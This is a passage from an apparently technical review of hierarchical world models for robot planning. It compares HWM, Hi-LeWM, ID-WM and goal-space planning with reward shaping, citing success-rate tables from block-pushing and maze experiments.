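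Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the single-level planner a picture of the gripper grasping the object. It then succeeded in 80% of attempts with both the cup and the box, as did HWM when given the same picture. The fine model could therefore predict the necessary movements well enough, but the planner had lacked a suitable subgoal. The drawer tasks fit this explanation, because the single-level planner solved only the two of seven that needed a straight push or pull.

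A single-level planner might find the detour with longer rollouts, but these would accumulate more error, so the two explanations overlap. Error growth probably matters more in the mazes. On the hardest ones, the single-level planner used rollouts of up to 250 steps, while HWM's coarse rollouts had at most 47 jumps. But HWM also had a much smaller search problem, and success rates alone can't show how much each difference contributed.

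### When a second level makes planning worse

Adding a coarse model doesn't always help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used HWM's method to add one to LeWorldModel, leaving the original model unchanged, and called the result Hi-LeWM. The table shows block-pushing success rates in percent, from 50 episodes with each of three random seeds.

| Steps to the goal | LeWorldModel alone | Hi-LeWM, free search | Hi-LeWM, search near recorded macro-actions | Same, with subgoals fixed at the start |
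|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| 50 | 52.7 | 38.7 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| 75 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 22.0 |

The second level lowered success at every distance when it used a free search over macro-actions. To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the generated subgoals with real later states from the recordings. This raised success at 50 steps to 73.3%, so the fine planner could reach good subgoals, and the main problem was generating them.

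They then ran the coarse model for two jumps and compared its predictions with the recorded states. With the recorded macro-actions, the squared error was 0.081 after the first jump and 0.216 after the second, growing as it usually does along a rollout. With macro-actions chosen by the search, the error was 0.347 after the first jump and 0.011 after the second.

This pattern suggests model exploitation. According to the coarse model, the chosen macro-actions end much closer to the recorded state than the macro-actions that actually led there. But the first subgoal, which the robot has to reach, is far from the recorded state. When the researchers turned these subgoals back into pictures, many were blurred or didn't match positions the block could reach, which makes it less likely that they belong to another good route.

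During training, the coarse model receives only macro-actions that the encoder produced from real movements, while the search can try any list of 32 numbers. Caselli and colleagues therefore made the search start from recorded sequences of macro-actions and change them only slightly. This nearly doubled LeWorldModel's success rate at 75 steps. At 50 steps, Hi-LeWM beat LeWorldModel only if it also chose all its subgoals at the start and followed them in order. The same approach did worse at 75 steps, where early mistakes have more time to affect the outcome and the robot can't revise its subgoals.

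These improvements may be somewhat overstated because each figure is the best result among several planner settings. At 50 steps, the paper lists eight settings for each version of Hi-LeWM and three for LeWorldModel. Choosing the best of more settings gives a more inflated score because of the optimizer's curse.

At least two things could explain why HWM did better than Hi-LeWM at block-pushing. Caselli and colleagues point to the higher capacity of the DINO-WM version, whose coarse model has 75 million parameters, compared with 12.5 million trainable parameters in Hi-LeWM. HWM also stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training, starts its search from their average and spread, and cuts off values outside their usual range. This limit on the search, which the basic version of Hi-LeWM lacked, may explain part of the difference.

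### Proposing only nearby states

*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, a system whose coarse model is designed to prevent impossible subgoals. The coarse model receives no actions as input. It is a diffusion model that generates states the robot could reach from its current state within a fixed number of steps.

The system trains on pairs of recorded states a fixed number of steps apart. It adds random noise to the later state, and the network learns to estimate that noise, given the earlier state. The trained model turns a vector of pure noise into a subgoal without adding further randomness, so from a given state, the same noise vector always leads to the same subgoal. The planner can therefore treat the noise vector as a macro-action.

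CEM searches for a sequence of five noise vectors. Each vector produces a subgoal from the previous one, and the search aims to bring the fifth subgoal close to the goal. The planner then uses the fine model to find actions that lead to each subgoal in turn. After the robot has tried to reach all five, the planner starts again from a new observation.

An ordinary coarse model can respond unpredictably to a macro-action unlike any in its training data. The noise vectors, by contrast, come from a known distribution, in which each number is usually between −2 and 2. A search can still find extreme vectors that produce unrealistic states, so ID-WM adds a penalty to the predicted cost:

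penalty = average of max(0, |zᵢ| − 2)

where zᵢ is one number in the noise vector. A value of 1.5 costs nothing, and a value of 3.5 adds 1.5 to the sum being averaged. Zhou and colleagues found that planning succeeded more often with the penalty than without it.

Their main test was block-pushing with random starts and goals, often hundreds of steps apart. Given exact positions instead of images, ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time and a single-level planner 21%, across 50 pairs of start and goal. ID-WM takes about three times as long to plan, so the researchers also let the single-level planner replan three times as often, which raised its success rate to only 28%. They conclude that the single-level planner fails because of compounding error, not too little search. But replanning more often doesn't make each search more thorough, so the planner may still have missed good long plans.

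Another experiment kept the plan's total length nearly constant while varying the length of each jump. Its training data included shifted and rotated copies of the recordings, and each block was five steps.

| Length of each jump | Number of subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 25 | 6% |
| 2 blocks | 12 | 48% |
| 3 blocks | 8 | 76% |
| 4 blocks | 6 | 86% |
| 5 blocks | 5 | 96% |

With 25 five-block jumps, success fell to 38%, so a long chain causes problems at the coarse level too. A longer chain compounds more error and gives CEM more noise vectors to choose, and both could contribute to the drop. The experiment tested no jumps longer than five blocks, so it doesn't show when jumps become too long. In HWM's mazes, success rose from 50% with six-step jumps to 78% with twelve-step jumps, then fell to 75% with fourteen-step jumps.

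Zhou and colleagues also compared ID-WM with HWM on block-pushing from images.

| Model | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | Random goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% | 26% |

ID-WM did best on the distant goals, but the comparison with HWM is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild the DINO-WM version of HWM because its code was not public, and their version succeeded 14% of the time at 75 steps, compared with 61% in the original paper. DINO-WM also did worse in their test than in that paper, so their test may have been harder.

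ID-WM learns from recordings which states are reachable, with no guarantee that every state it generates is possible. Its routes can also be slow because the planner scores only the last predicted state, not the time taken. In a medium-sized maze, its successful attempts averaged 164 steps, compared with 34 for a method with a learned value function. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a coarse model without actions. It predicts the next subgoal from the current state, partly to avoid needing a picture of the goal.

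### Using the abstract plan as advice

All these planners send the robot to the subgoals they choose, so a badly placed subgoal can make the route longer or impossible. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) uses the abstract plan only to speed up reinforcement learning, so the agent doesn't have to visit the subgoals.

A designer first chooses a small set of subgoals and, for each one, a surrounding region from which the agent can try to reach it. The agent learns a skill for reaching each subgoal and two numbers for each nearby state s and subgoal g:

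- r(s, g) is the discounted reward it can expect on the way.
- Γ(s, g) is the discounted probability of getting there, which is lower for a longer trip.

These models never generate a state, so they can't produce the false states that mislead Dyna. The agent calculates the value of each subgoal from its neighbours, and then the value of each state from nearby subgoals:

v(g) = max over nearby g′ of [r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′)·v(g′)]

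v*(s) = max over nearby g of [r(s, g) + Γ(s, g)·v(g)]

With only a few subgoals, this takes little computation. The agent then learns from its real experience as usual, but adds γv*(s′) − v*(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′.

Suppose that in the two rooms the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the door and the goal are both subgoals. The robot starts five steps from the door and ten from the goal, so its starting value is 0.9⁹, or 0.387. A step towards the door leads to a state worth 0.430, so the added reward is 0.9 × 0.430 − 0.387 = 0. A step at the wall leaves the robot five steps from the door, so the value stays at 0.387 and the added reward is 0.9 × 0.387 − 0.387, or about −0.04. The robot learns immediately that the second move is worse, without having to reach the goal.

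This method of adding rewards, called *potential-based reward shaping*, doesn't change which policy is best, even if v* is wrong. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for one term:

Σ γᵗ[γv*(sₜ₊₁) − v*(sₜ)] = −v*(s₀)

The result depends only on the starting state. It shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

Lo and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms and in two tasks of steering a ball around obstacles. In all three, the agent learned much faster than the same learner without subgoals, though in the ball tasks both learners eventually reached the goal in about the same number of steps. The agent learned well even though its models were off by up to 20% in some places. An agent that learned directly from the subgoal values learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy.

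The guarantee concerns which policy is best and doesn't ensure that the agent will find it. The agent settled on a poor policy when its models were barely trained. It did the same in the four rooms when the only subgoal near the goal was on the longer of two routes. The false advice made the agent less likely to try the better route, and the agent didn't explore enough to correct this.

With a deep network, the added rewards were sometimes ten times as large as the real ones, and the agent again learned a poor policy. Multiplying the added rewards by 0.1 solved the problem without losing the guarantee, because it has the same effect as using a smaller v*. Limiting each added reward to between −1 and 1 also worked, but the terms no longer cancel exactly, so the guarantee doesn't hold.
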